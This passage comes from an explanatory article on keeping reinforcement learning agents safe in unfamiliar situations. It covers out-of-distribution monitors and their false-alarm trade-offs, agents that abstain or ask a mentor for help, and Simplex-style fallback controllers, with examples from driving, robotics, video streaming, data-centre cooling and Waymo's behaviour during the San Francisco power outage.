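Suppose this robot meets one dangerous, unfamiliar situation per shift, and the monitor always detects it. With a 1% false-alarm rate, only one alarm in 2,881 would be real. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts.

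To raise only one false alarm per shift, the monitor could flag at most one in 288,000 normal decisions. A developer would need a long record of normal operation to choose a threshold that meets this limit, because the highest scores in a short record are a poor guide to events that rare. A threshold that high would also delay real alarms, as PEDM's did in the lander.

Developers can instead require several high scores in a row to trigger an alarm. If each normal step had an independent 1% chance of a high score, three in a row would begin about once in a million steps, or once every 28 hours at ten decisions a second. But consecutive observations are usually almost identical, so a high score on one step makes another likely on the next, and false alarms would be more frequent than this. Requiring three high scores would also delay every real alarm by at least two steps.

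Averaging scores over time involves a similar trade-off. In the irreversibility study, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC for medium-sized faults from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Four extra steps would matter little to a slow warehouse robot but could be too many for an arm that must stop 10 to 20 steps before a box falls.

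### What a detection guarantee assumes

Prashant and colleagues propose a monitor that, they write, guarantees a chosen rate of detection. It works as follows:

1. Train five autoencoders in the training environment to rebuild each next state, given the state before it.
2. Run the agent there for more steps, and sort all the rebuilding errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose δ, the share of unfamiliar transitions that the monitor may miss, and use the error at that position in the list as the threshold.
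4. Raise an alarm if none of the five errors for a new transition is below the threshold.

With 10,000 sorted errors and a δ of 0.05, the threshold is the 500th smallest error and the guaranteed detection rate is 95%. But 95% of normal errors are also above this threshold. If the five networks' errors were independent, all five would be above it for 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of normal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and use several networks partly to reduce false alarms.

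The guarantee also requires the sorted errors to be numerous and representative of training. Even then, they come only from the training environment, so they do not show how large errors will be elsewhere. Calculating a detection rate from them requires assuming that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones do. If the errors were equally large, the monitor would raise an alarm for 77% of transitions, whether unfamiliar or normal, and its alarms would not help tell the two apart.

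The underlying method, conformal prediction, can provide a different guarantee that limits false alarms. If a developer sets the threshold for one network at the 95th percentile of its errors on normal calibration transitions, about 5% of new normal transitions will produce errors above it, provided that they come from the same conditions. This guarantee does not cover missed detections.

The monitor can still be useful without the guarantee. When Prashant and colleagues changed the physics or disturbed the actions in four simulated tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, while PEDM's ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. The monitor can also respond to states that were rare in training, because its networks reconstruct those states less accurately.

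## Training an agent to abstain or ask for help

A monitor outside the policy can signal when the agent doesn't know what to do. Developers can also build this ability into the policy by giving the agent an extra action that hands the decision to someone else. For example, Hoel and colleagues' truck agent could have an eleventh action that calls a remote driver. The agent would then have to learn during training when to use it.

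### When abstaining pays

Kang and colleagues used a simple version of this action in an image-classification task. A program earned 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8, so the program should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. At 90% confidence a guess gains 0.5 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.5.

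The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident the program should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0, the program should answer when its confidence is above c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 99. This rule works only if the confidence is accurate. With a penalty of 4, a program that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time would keep answering and lose an average of 1 point per answer.

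In a control task, each decision also affects later ones, so the agent has to compare long-term returns. Let M(s) be the return if a mentor (a person or trusted controller) takes over in state s, and let c now be the cost of asking. The agent should act for itself only if

max Q(s, a) > M(s) − c

where the maximum is over its own actions. If the truck's best action is worth 6, the mentor's driving is worth 9 and asking costs 2, then asking is worth 7 and the truck should ask. If asking costs 4, it should drive on.

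The Q-values in this rule have to account for the option of asking later. If a truck detects something unclear 150 metres ahead, driving on for a second may be the best choice, because the object may turn out to be harmless and the mentor could still help at 125 metres. An agent that learns to ask fewer questions may therefore wait until it is almost too late for help, and a small error in its estimates could make it wait too long.

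### The abstain action must extrapolate too

The same network estimates the value of asking for help, so when the truck approached a stopped car, the network would have to extrapolate that value like any other Q-value. If the estimate were too low, the truck would drive on.

Ordinary training may even push the estimate in the wrong direction. Once the agent drives as well as its mentor in the training environment, asking gains nothing there and still reduces its reward. If driving is worth 10 and asking is worth 8 in nearly every state the agent visits, the simplest pattern for the network to learn is that driving is always worth 2 more, and it may apply that pattern to a road it has never seen.

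The same incentives apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Deducting 4 points for a wrong answer lowers the guess's average score to −3.75. But the model still learns from its training questions when to abstain, and this behavior may generalize as narrowly as holding still did for Jang and colleagues' robot policies.

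Designers can make abstention depend less on how the network extrapolates. They can arrange the rewards so that the network abstains by default, build an output that is certain to be selected far from the training data, or have something outside the network decide when to abstain.

### Making abstention the default answer

If a network that predicts rewards drifts towards a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs, as many of Kang and colleagues' networks did, its prediction for each option approaches that option's average reward in training. With ten equally common classes, any particular class is correct for one image in ten, so naming it earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. Abstaining always earns 0, so a network whose predictions reach these averages will abstain.

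Kang and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. Their program predicted the reward for each option and chose the one with the highest prediction. It abstained more often as the images became less familiar, even though it had trained only on familiar ones. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label in its training. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, and the gap in reward widened as the images became less familiar.

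The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard classifier, which could also have abstained if the researchers had applied the 80% rule to its probabilities. They applied such a rule to a third program, after using the unfamiliar test images to correct its confidence. A developer would not have those images, so the researchers treated the third program's score as an upper limit. They also write that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones for this task.

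The method is harder to apply to driving. In the earlier example of a truck's average values, holding speed was worth 10 in 95% of training states but only 9.0 on average. A network that drifts to its averages will hand over only if handing over is worth more than 9.0, but if it is worth more than 10, the truck will also hand over on every clear stretch of road. The designers therefore have to set the value of handing over between 9.0 and 10. Even at 9.5, the truck would call the mentor in the 5% of familiar states where it could have braked by itself. In the image task, any value between −3.5 and almost 1 would have worked. That range is wider because naming a particular class is usually wrong, while holding speed is usually right.

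The default answer also offers no protection when the drift does not occur, as with the noisy photographs of faces. Kang and colleagues did not test it on sequences of decisions.

### An output that wins far from the data

The simplest extra output is a class called "none of these", with a logit computed like any other. Far from the data, however, this logit may grow more slowly than the rest. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gave the extra class a logit that grows faster. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, the logit is

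z = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

where every weight w must be positive. The ordinary logits use the same numbers without squaring them.

Suppose there is a single hidden number g, an ordinary class has the logit 3g, and the extra class has the logit 0.1g². At g = 10, the ordinary logit is 30 and the extra one is 10. They are equal at g = 30, and at g = 100 the ordinary logit is 300 and the extra one is 1,000. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, under an assumption much like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction.

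Tests of the method used five image datasets. Each network had a threshold set to let 95% of familiar images pass, and the tests measured how many unfamiliar ones also passed. When the unfamiliar images were random values multiplied by 10,000, standard networks passed at least 99% of them and the new network passed none.

Realistic unfamiliar images were harder to reject. A network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object in small photographs passed 25.9% of them with the new output, compared with 77.2% for a standard network. But a network with an ordinary "none of these" class passed 27.5%, about the same given the variation between training runs. The networks with the new output and the "none of these" class had both also trained on 300,000 random images as examples of "none of these", so the examples probably account for most of the improvement and the squared logit for little of it.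 Another method, which fitted bell curves to the network's hidden numbers, also rejected every far-away image but passed 66.0% of the realistic ones. A network guaranteed to reject extremely far-away inputs can evidently still pass many nearer ones.

The stopped car in the truck example was a near case, since its relative speed was 2.5 times that of the slowest car, not 10,000 times. A driving agent would also need its own collection of unfamiliar scenes to train the extra output, but a developer who thought of including stopped cars could have put them in the simulator instead. The experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how well such an output would work in a policy.

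### Asking when nothing similar is on record

An engineer can also write the rule for asking by hand. The agent compares the current state with the states for which the right action is known, and asks for help if the nearest one is more than a distance ε away. This rule has no learned output that could extrapolate badly, but its reliability depends on the distance measure, which can fail to reflect a danger, as it did with the robot arm's heavy boxes.

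An agent that asks for help in every new situation might never stop asking, even with a perfect measure of distance. Learning theory has some precise results on how many questions a careful learner needs to ask.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that must respond to each input by either predicting the output to within a chosen tolerance or answering "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the true output, possibly with some noise. A run fails if any prediction falls outside the tolerance, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound. The inputs can arrive in any order, even one that an opponent chooses, which suits reinforcement learning because the agent's actions change what it observes next.

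In their example, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent does not know the weights. After one trip along the middle route, it knows that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can subtract to find that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2. It cannot work out the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), because no combination of the first two roads produces those features.

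A learner that always gives an answer might settle on weights of (1, 1, 1), which fit the data perfectly. It would then estimate the cost of the top route at 14 and keep taking the middle one, which costs 13. The true weights are (1, 2, 0), so the top route actually costs 12. A learner that recognises the gap in its knowledge tries the top route once and discovers its true cost. This is sensible here because the worst outcome is a high-cost trip. If a wrong turn could destroy the vehicle, the agent would have to get the answer from someone else.

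### What limits the number of questions

The number of times a learner returns "I don't know" depends mainly on how many hypotheses it has to consider. One of Li and colleagues' methods keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If they all give the same prediction, the method returns it. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know" and deletes the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 90 can return it at most 89 times.

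They illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them whenever both are present. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so a learner needs to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times and can predict every other evening correctly. A learner that memorised what happened with each group of customers might need to give that answer 1,024 times.

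An ensemble is a rough version of this method. Its ten networks are a small sample of all the networks that would fit the training data, while the careful learner would have to check every one. For almost any unfamiliar input, some of those networks would disagree, so the learner would output "I don't know" for nearly everything new. To predict anything beyond its data, it has to rule out some explanations in advance, and its accuracy then depends on the true explanation being among those it kept.

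An agent needs to ask more questions when outcomes are random. Under Li and colleagues' bound, estimating a biased coin's probability of heads with 95% confidence takes 185 flips for accuracy to within 0.1 and 18,445 flips for accuracy to within 0.01.

An agent that must never make a mistake may have to ask for help very often. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the agent has to find out which of n possible conditions matter. If it can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, it will make at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 when n is 40. If it must never be wrong, it may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, or about a million when n is 40.

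### An agent that rarely asks

Plaut and colleagues (2024) study whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking a mentor for help less and less often. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who answers with the action they would take. The agent never observes how risky an action was, because in reality we see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. The goal is for the agent to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run.

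They first prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls towards zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. There are far more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections. There are also far more steps than sections, so the risks add up.

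For example, suppose a million steps are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes about 450,000 risky steps. Its chance of getting through all of them safely is about 1 in 77,000.

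Real tasks are rarely as unpredictable as the one in the proof, where the safe action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next and longer runs have more sections. A mentor's driving, for example, follows patterns that carry over from one situation to another, such as braking harder at higher speeds.

### When a mentor is enough

The positive result in the same paper uses such patterns and makes two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. A family is simple enough if it cannot fit every possible set of answers once there are more than a few situations. For example, no rule of the form "brake above some speed" can fit a mentor who brakes at 10 metres per second but not at 20.

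The other assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If two states are a distance d apart, taking the mentor's action for one state in the other adds at most L × d to the risk, where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the added risk is at most 0.02.

The agent then works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
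2. The agent looks for the nearest state on record in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep the learning algorithm accurate.

The learning algorithm limits how many times the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the added risk each time to L × ε. The total added risk is therefore at most the limit on the number of differences multiplied by L × ε. Plaut and colleagues prove that this total and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help can both approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

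A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions change later states. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though nobody resets the environment and some mistakes are permanent. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it would be reckless if the mentor were.

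### The price of many dimensions

The guarantee describes what happens in very long runs, and how long depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a state. The 2025 paper sets the distance threshold at

ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

where T is the number of steps in the run. The agent also asks at random on a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of the steps that pass the distance check. For a run of a million steps, these formulas give:

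| Measurements per state | Distance threshold | Share of familiar steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 103 (the truck's input) | 0.88 | 94% |

The threshold has to rise with n because covering a space with more dimensions takes many more recorded states. If every measurement runs from 0 to 1, it takes about 1,000 recorded states to have one within 0.001 of any point on a line. In ten dimensions, the same spacing would take about 10³⁰. Under the formula, the agent therefore treats much less similar states as familiar, which weakens the safety bound, and it still asks about half the time. With ten measurements, a run would need 10⁴⁴ steps for the random questions to fall to 1% of steps.

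These numbers come from a worst-case bound for an agent that starts with no data, and a practical system would probably need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial dataset could greatly improve the bounds. Describing the truck's state with a few numbers instead of 103 could also help, if those few captured most of what matters.

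However, that description has to reflect danger. In an example from the paper, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre one normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar. The proof assumes that the agent can compute the relevant distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

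### Asking after getting stuck

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to call for help when they could not continue, for example after a robot arm had pushed an object off the table. A person then reset the scene and labelled some of the states the agent had visited as reversible or irreversible. A classifier learned from these labels to recognise irreversible states, and the agent learned to avoid them because each one was scored below the lowest possible reward.

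The person needs to label only a few states because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. They can check the middle of a recording, then the middle of the half that contains the first irreversible state, and so on. For 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels. In simulated tasks with objects, the agents needed about 100 interventions in three million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

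This greatly reduces the supervision needed during training, where someone can put the object back. However, the classifier learns to recognize dead ends from agents that reached them, so the method would not suit a truck on a real road.

### Asking a mentor in a new environment

An agent may need to ask for help before it makes a mistake, but have had no chance to practise asking. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study agents that train without any contact with an expert and then have to decide, in a changed environment, when to act and when to yield control. The researchers built a benchmark for this problem, with simulated experts and tasks from several domains.

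Some of the same researchers had tried a version of this in CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ignores a coin placed elsewhere. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent in 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it ask for help from a second agent that had trained on levels of this kind. They compared methods that asked for help on the same share of steps, rather than setting a penalty for each question, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

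In their first five methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities or logits looked uncertain, such as when their entropy was high. All five collected more coins than an agent without help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself, which was the only thing that differed from training.

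The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which scored how unusual each observation was. Scoring the screen image worked barely better than using the action probabilities, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. Scoring the numbers in the policy network's second-to-last layer worked clearly better, but the timing of the agent's requests for help had no connection with the coin appearing.

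An agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the five methods based on action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many of them came early in the level, when the mentor could still steer the agent towards the coin. Asking at random would not work in a task with one decisive step, because an agent that asks on a random 20% of steps has an 80% chance of not asking on that one.

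To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the levels with moved coins to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other method. A developer could not normally use this approach, because the new environment would not be available for training. The program that read the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not.

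The other program took the policy network's internal numbers as input. It asked for help less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy network probably does not represent the coin at all, since running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward. If so, no rule for asking for help that relies only on the network's internal numbers could detect that the coin had moved.

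## What takes control when the agent abstains

An agent that outputs "I don't know" leaves a moving machine without a command, so something else has to supply one. In the stopped-car test, the networks' disagreement prevented a crash only because Hoel and colleagues had also written a rule that made the truck brake. The fallback policy is the controller or fixed manoeuvre that takes over. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) judge detection by whether it leaves the system enough time to reach a safe state.

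### What makes a state safe

A machine can be past saving before it crashes, like Kang's drone flying at a tree. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore call a state safe only if a specified controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. If that controller simply brakes with deceleration a, a car moving at speed v is safe while its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead is greater than

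v² / (2a)

Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. A robot arm over an empty table can stay still indefinitely, so stopping it is a good fallback.

A car that stops in a motorway lane can no longer hit anything ahead, but it becomes an obstacle like the one the truck agent failed to handle. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the fallback has to steer and check for traffic, so it needs working sensors and some driving skill.

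A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace instead. This works only until the fuel runs low.

For a patient who cannot breathe unaided, switching off the ventilator would be the worst choice available. A fallback could instead deliver breaths at a rate and pressure that a clinician chose beforehand, and sound an alarm. This is safe only while those settings suit the patient.

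### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers often combine a learned controller with a fallback in a design called the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler trusted controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each step, the monitor does the following:

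1. It reads the machine's state and the command that the learned controller proposes.
2. It works out where that command could take the machine by the next step.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

If the machine starts in a state that the trusted controller can handle, this rule keeps it in such states, however bad the learned controller's commands are. Engineers therefore have to verify the trusted controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the learned controller's neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the verification when the network changes.

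The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover, so it must allow for the time until the next decision. Hoel and colleagues' truck needs 78 metres to stop from highway speed and travels another 25 metres between decisions, so a monitor would have to switch when a stopped car was still 103 metres away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of margin, along with two methods that are more exact and calculate which states the machine could reach in one step.

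This monitor checks whether the machine can recover, not whether the situation is familiar. A harmless novelty would not trigger it, though such novelties often triggered the monitors in the box-moving study. But its calculation needs a correct model of the machine and its surroundings. The truck would need 312 metres to stop on an icy road where it could brake only gently, so a monitor calculating for a dry road would switch far too late.

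In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Its learned controller came from offline reinforcement learning. The trusted controller steered towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

The researchers simulated this controller from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths to find out where it could recover. In the region where it reliably recovered, it strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. The robot can move 0.05 metres between decisions, so they reduced the limit for switching to 0.631 metres.

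They then tested a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a simulated track with square corners, it strayed up to 2.753 metres by itself and up to 0.936 metres with the monitor and fallback. The second figure is within the 1-metre limit but above the 0.681 metres that the analysis had predicted, because the sharp corners put the trusted controller, as well as the learned one, in situations that the simulated paths had not included.

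A controller usually has to be simple to be proved safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks while the system runs, so the fallback can be a neural network. They prove that their design is safe even if the main controller and the fallback both sometimes propose unsafe commands.

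### Returning control to the agent

If the monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as the machine is safe, that controller may repeat the command that caused the switch, and the machine can then alternate rapidly between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out motors and give passengers an abrupt ride. Jäger and colleagues note that rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when each controller would be stable by itself.

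One remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. Jäger and colleagues set this to 12.45 seconds, the longest the trusted controller took to return to the path in their simulations. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the learned controller if a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch soon, or if the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, address the same problem at the first handover. Their measure of unfamiliarity is too noisy for one reading to justify a switch, so they smooth the readings and compare the result with the averages of normal episodes. When they slightly lightened the background of a simple arcade game, the system took about 50 steps to call for a handover in one example. That delay is harmless in a game but would be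 too long for the box-moving arm.

A fallback can also prevent an agent from learning to avoid its own mistakes during training. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the fallback replaced every command from which it could not have recovered, and the agent learned from the replacement. In the other, the agent received a penalty for issuing such a command, and the episode ended safely. They then tested each controller without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Controllers trained with replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

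### When the fallback interferes

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a fallback for the human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

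The system's designers ranked "do no harm" as its first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. A sudden pull-up during a landing or while refuelling in the air could itself cause an accident, so the system must not activate then. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, the designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

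Waiting this long avoids needless interventions, but it requires accurate terrain data and a manoeuvre with a predictable result. If either is uncertain, the system needs a wider margin and will intervene more often.

### Switching policies in video streaming

The most direct comparison of switching signals is in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020), which studied Pensieve, an agent that chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of an online video. Higher quality needs more data, and playback pauses if the network is too slow. The score rises with quality and falls with every pause or change in quality. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that worked well on many kinds of network.

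The researchers used six sets of network speeds, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four generated from probability distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave six familiar combinations and 30 unfamiliar ones.

Pensieve beat Buffer-Based in all six familiar tests. In unfamiliar ones it usually lost, and it sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random. The researchers then had Buffer-Based take over from Pensieve when a signal triggered the switch, and they compared three such signals. They set the thresholds so that all three versions earned the same score in familiar conditions.

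| Signal | What triggers the switch | Training time | Result in the 30 unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Recent network speeds differ from those in training | Under 8 seconds | Best average and best worst case |
| Agent ensemble | Separately trained agents prefer different qualities | About 8 hours per agent | Average below random choice |
| Value ensemble | Networks predict different future scores for one agent | About 4 hours per network | Best single result |

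All three versions had a better average, median and worst case than Pensieve alone. In familiar conditions, they scored between Pensieve and Buffer-Based, because they sometimes switched when Pensieve would have done better.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that the agent ensemble did badly because its members had learned different but equally good policies. They would then disagree even in familiar conditions, as two good drivers might pass a slow car on different sides. Matching the other versions' scores in familiar conditions required a threshold loose enough to allow this disagreement, so it also missed unfamiliar conditions. The value networks avoid this problem because they all evaluated the same agent.

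For such cases, Eilers and colleagues propose finding the most similar familiar situation and subtracting the agents' disagreement there from their disagreement in the current one. In their small grid world, this helped to distinguish disagreement caused by missing experience from disagreement caused by a choice between good options. The method still requires a way to decide which familiar situation is most similar.

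The streaming results, which Rotman and colleagues call preliminary, are good evidence that a fallback can improve performance. They are weaker evidence that it can prevent accidents, because a bad choice in streaming only spoils a few seconds of video and Buffer-Based can take over at any moment.

### Cooling buildings

Cooling systems change slowly, which gives a monitor time to check each command. In 2016, software from Google and its AI company DeepMind began recommending data-centre cooling settings to human operators. By 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

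According to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*, neural networks received data from hundreds of sensors every five minutes and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the system estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the chosen action against the operators' list of safety limits, and the data centre checked it again before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time.

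Removing individual actions is similar to how the truck ensemble rejected a lane change but allowed gentle braking. ITPro calls Google's system reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because a system can predict the effects of actions without having learned a policy by trial and error.

The survey does count a later experiment that DeepMind and Google ran in two commercial buildings with the equipment company Trane. Each building's existing controller took over when the agent had no safe action left. The agent avoided actions that might later break a temperature or safety limit, and it left a margin for errors in its predictions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These results come from live trials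 rather than a long-term rollout, and the margin protects a building only if the predictions are roughly right.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Stopping and asking for help can be safe for one car but harmful when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped before intersections with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve. Waymo suspended its service.

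Waymo's driving system is not a single reinforcement learning policy. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but that a car would occasionally request confirmation that its choice was safe. The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of signals where cars got stuck.

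The cars had a rule for the situation and could ask for help, but the fallback was weak when many cars needed it at once. If 600 cars each ask one question every five hours, and each answer takes a minute, two people can handle the 120 questions an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, answering the 3,600 questions an hour takes 60 people. Cars waiting for an answer also block the cars behind them, which may then need help too. Treating each car's requests as independent would leave out this effect.

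In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Reuters reported that the confirmation process dated from the company's early deployment. Waymo said it was adapting the process to its larger fleet and would send cars information about power cuts so that they could drive more decisively. Two outside experts, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, said that once their fleets pass a certain size, operators should need additional permits to show they can handle large-scale failures.

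### What safety standards require

Older safety standards deal mainly with broken parts and design errors, but a learned controller can fail while working as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of failure. According to Haider and colleagues, developers must set criteria for acceptable remaining risk and consider dangerous conditions that nobody identified during design. Because tests before release cannot reveal all of these conditions, the standard also calls for safety measures during operation. A monitor with a fallback is one such measure.

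The standard gives little detail on which criteria to use for a particular machine-learning method. Another document, ISO/PAS 8800, is meant to apply the standard's principles to machine learning more generally, but it was still in development when Haider and colleagues wrote in 2024.

Eilers and colleagues recommend a written safety argument that lists the ways a monitor could fail to prevent harm. Developers then have to show that each failure is unlikely or unimportant. For a robotaxi, the list could include the case where every car requests help at once.

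Hobbs and colleagues report that developers in commercial aviation must meet strict safety requirements for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a failure was rarer than this, they would need about three billion flight hours without one. Hobbs and colleagues therefore see runtime assurance as a practical route to approval for learned controllers, since engineers can analyse the simpler parts mathematically. They caution that this approach still requires some confidence in the learned controller.

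### Whether a good fallback makes the agent pointless

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an operator may still need the agent even if a simple controller can always take over safely, because the two controllers need not be able to do the same job. A fallback controller that pulls a taxi over can keep its passenger safe, but it can't get them to the airport.

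Some fallbacks can do the agent's whole job, but less well. Buffer-Based can stream a video by itself, but Pensieve with a switch to Buffer-Based performed better on familiar networks. In the Trane trials, the existing controllers could cool the buildings without the agent, but the agent saved energy.

Results from the delivery robot support the objection. In simulation, Jäger and colleagues ran each controller 30 times on a curved track and 30 times on the square one. The table gives average speeds in metres per second and the greatest distance from the path in metres, this time with the fully trained agent.

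| Controller | Speed, curved | Distance, curved | Speed, square | Distance, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.498 | 0.202 | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Agent alone | 0.544 | 0.227 | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Agent with fallback | 0.543 | 0.192 | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.995 | 0.337 | 0.949 | 0.734 |

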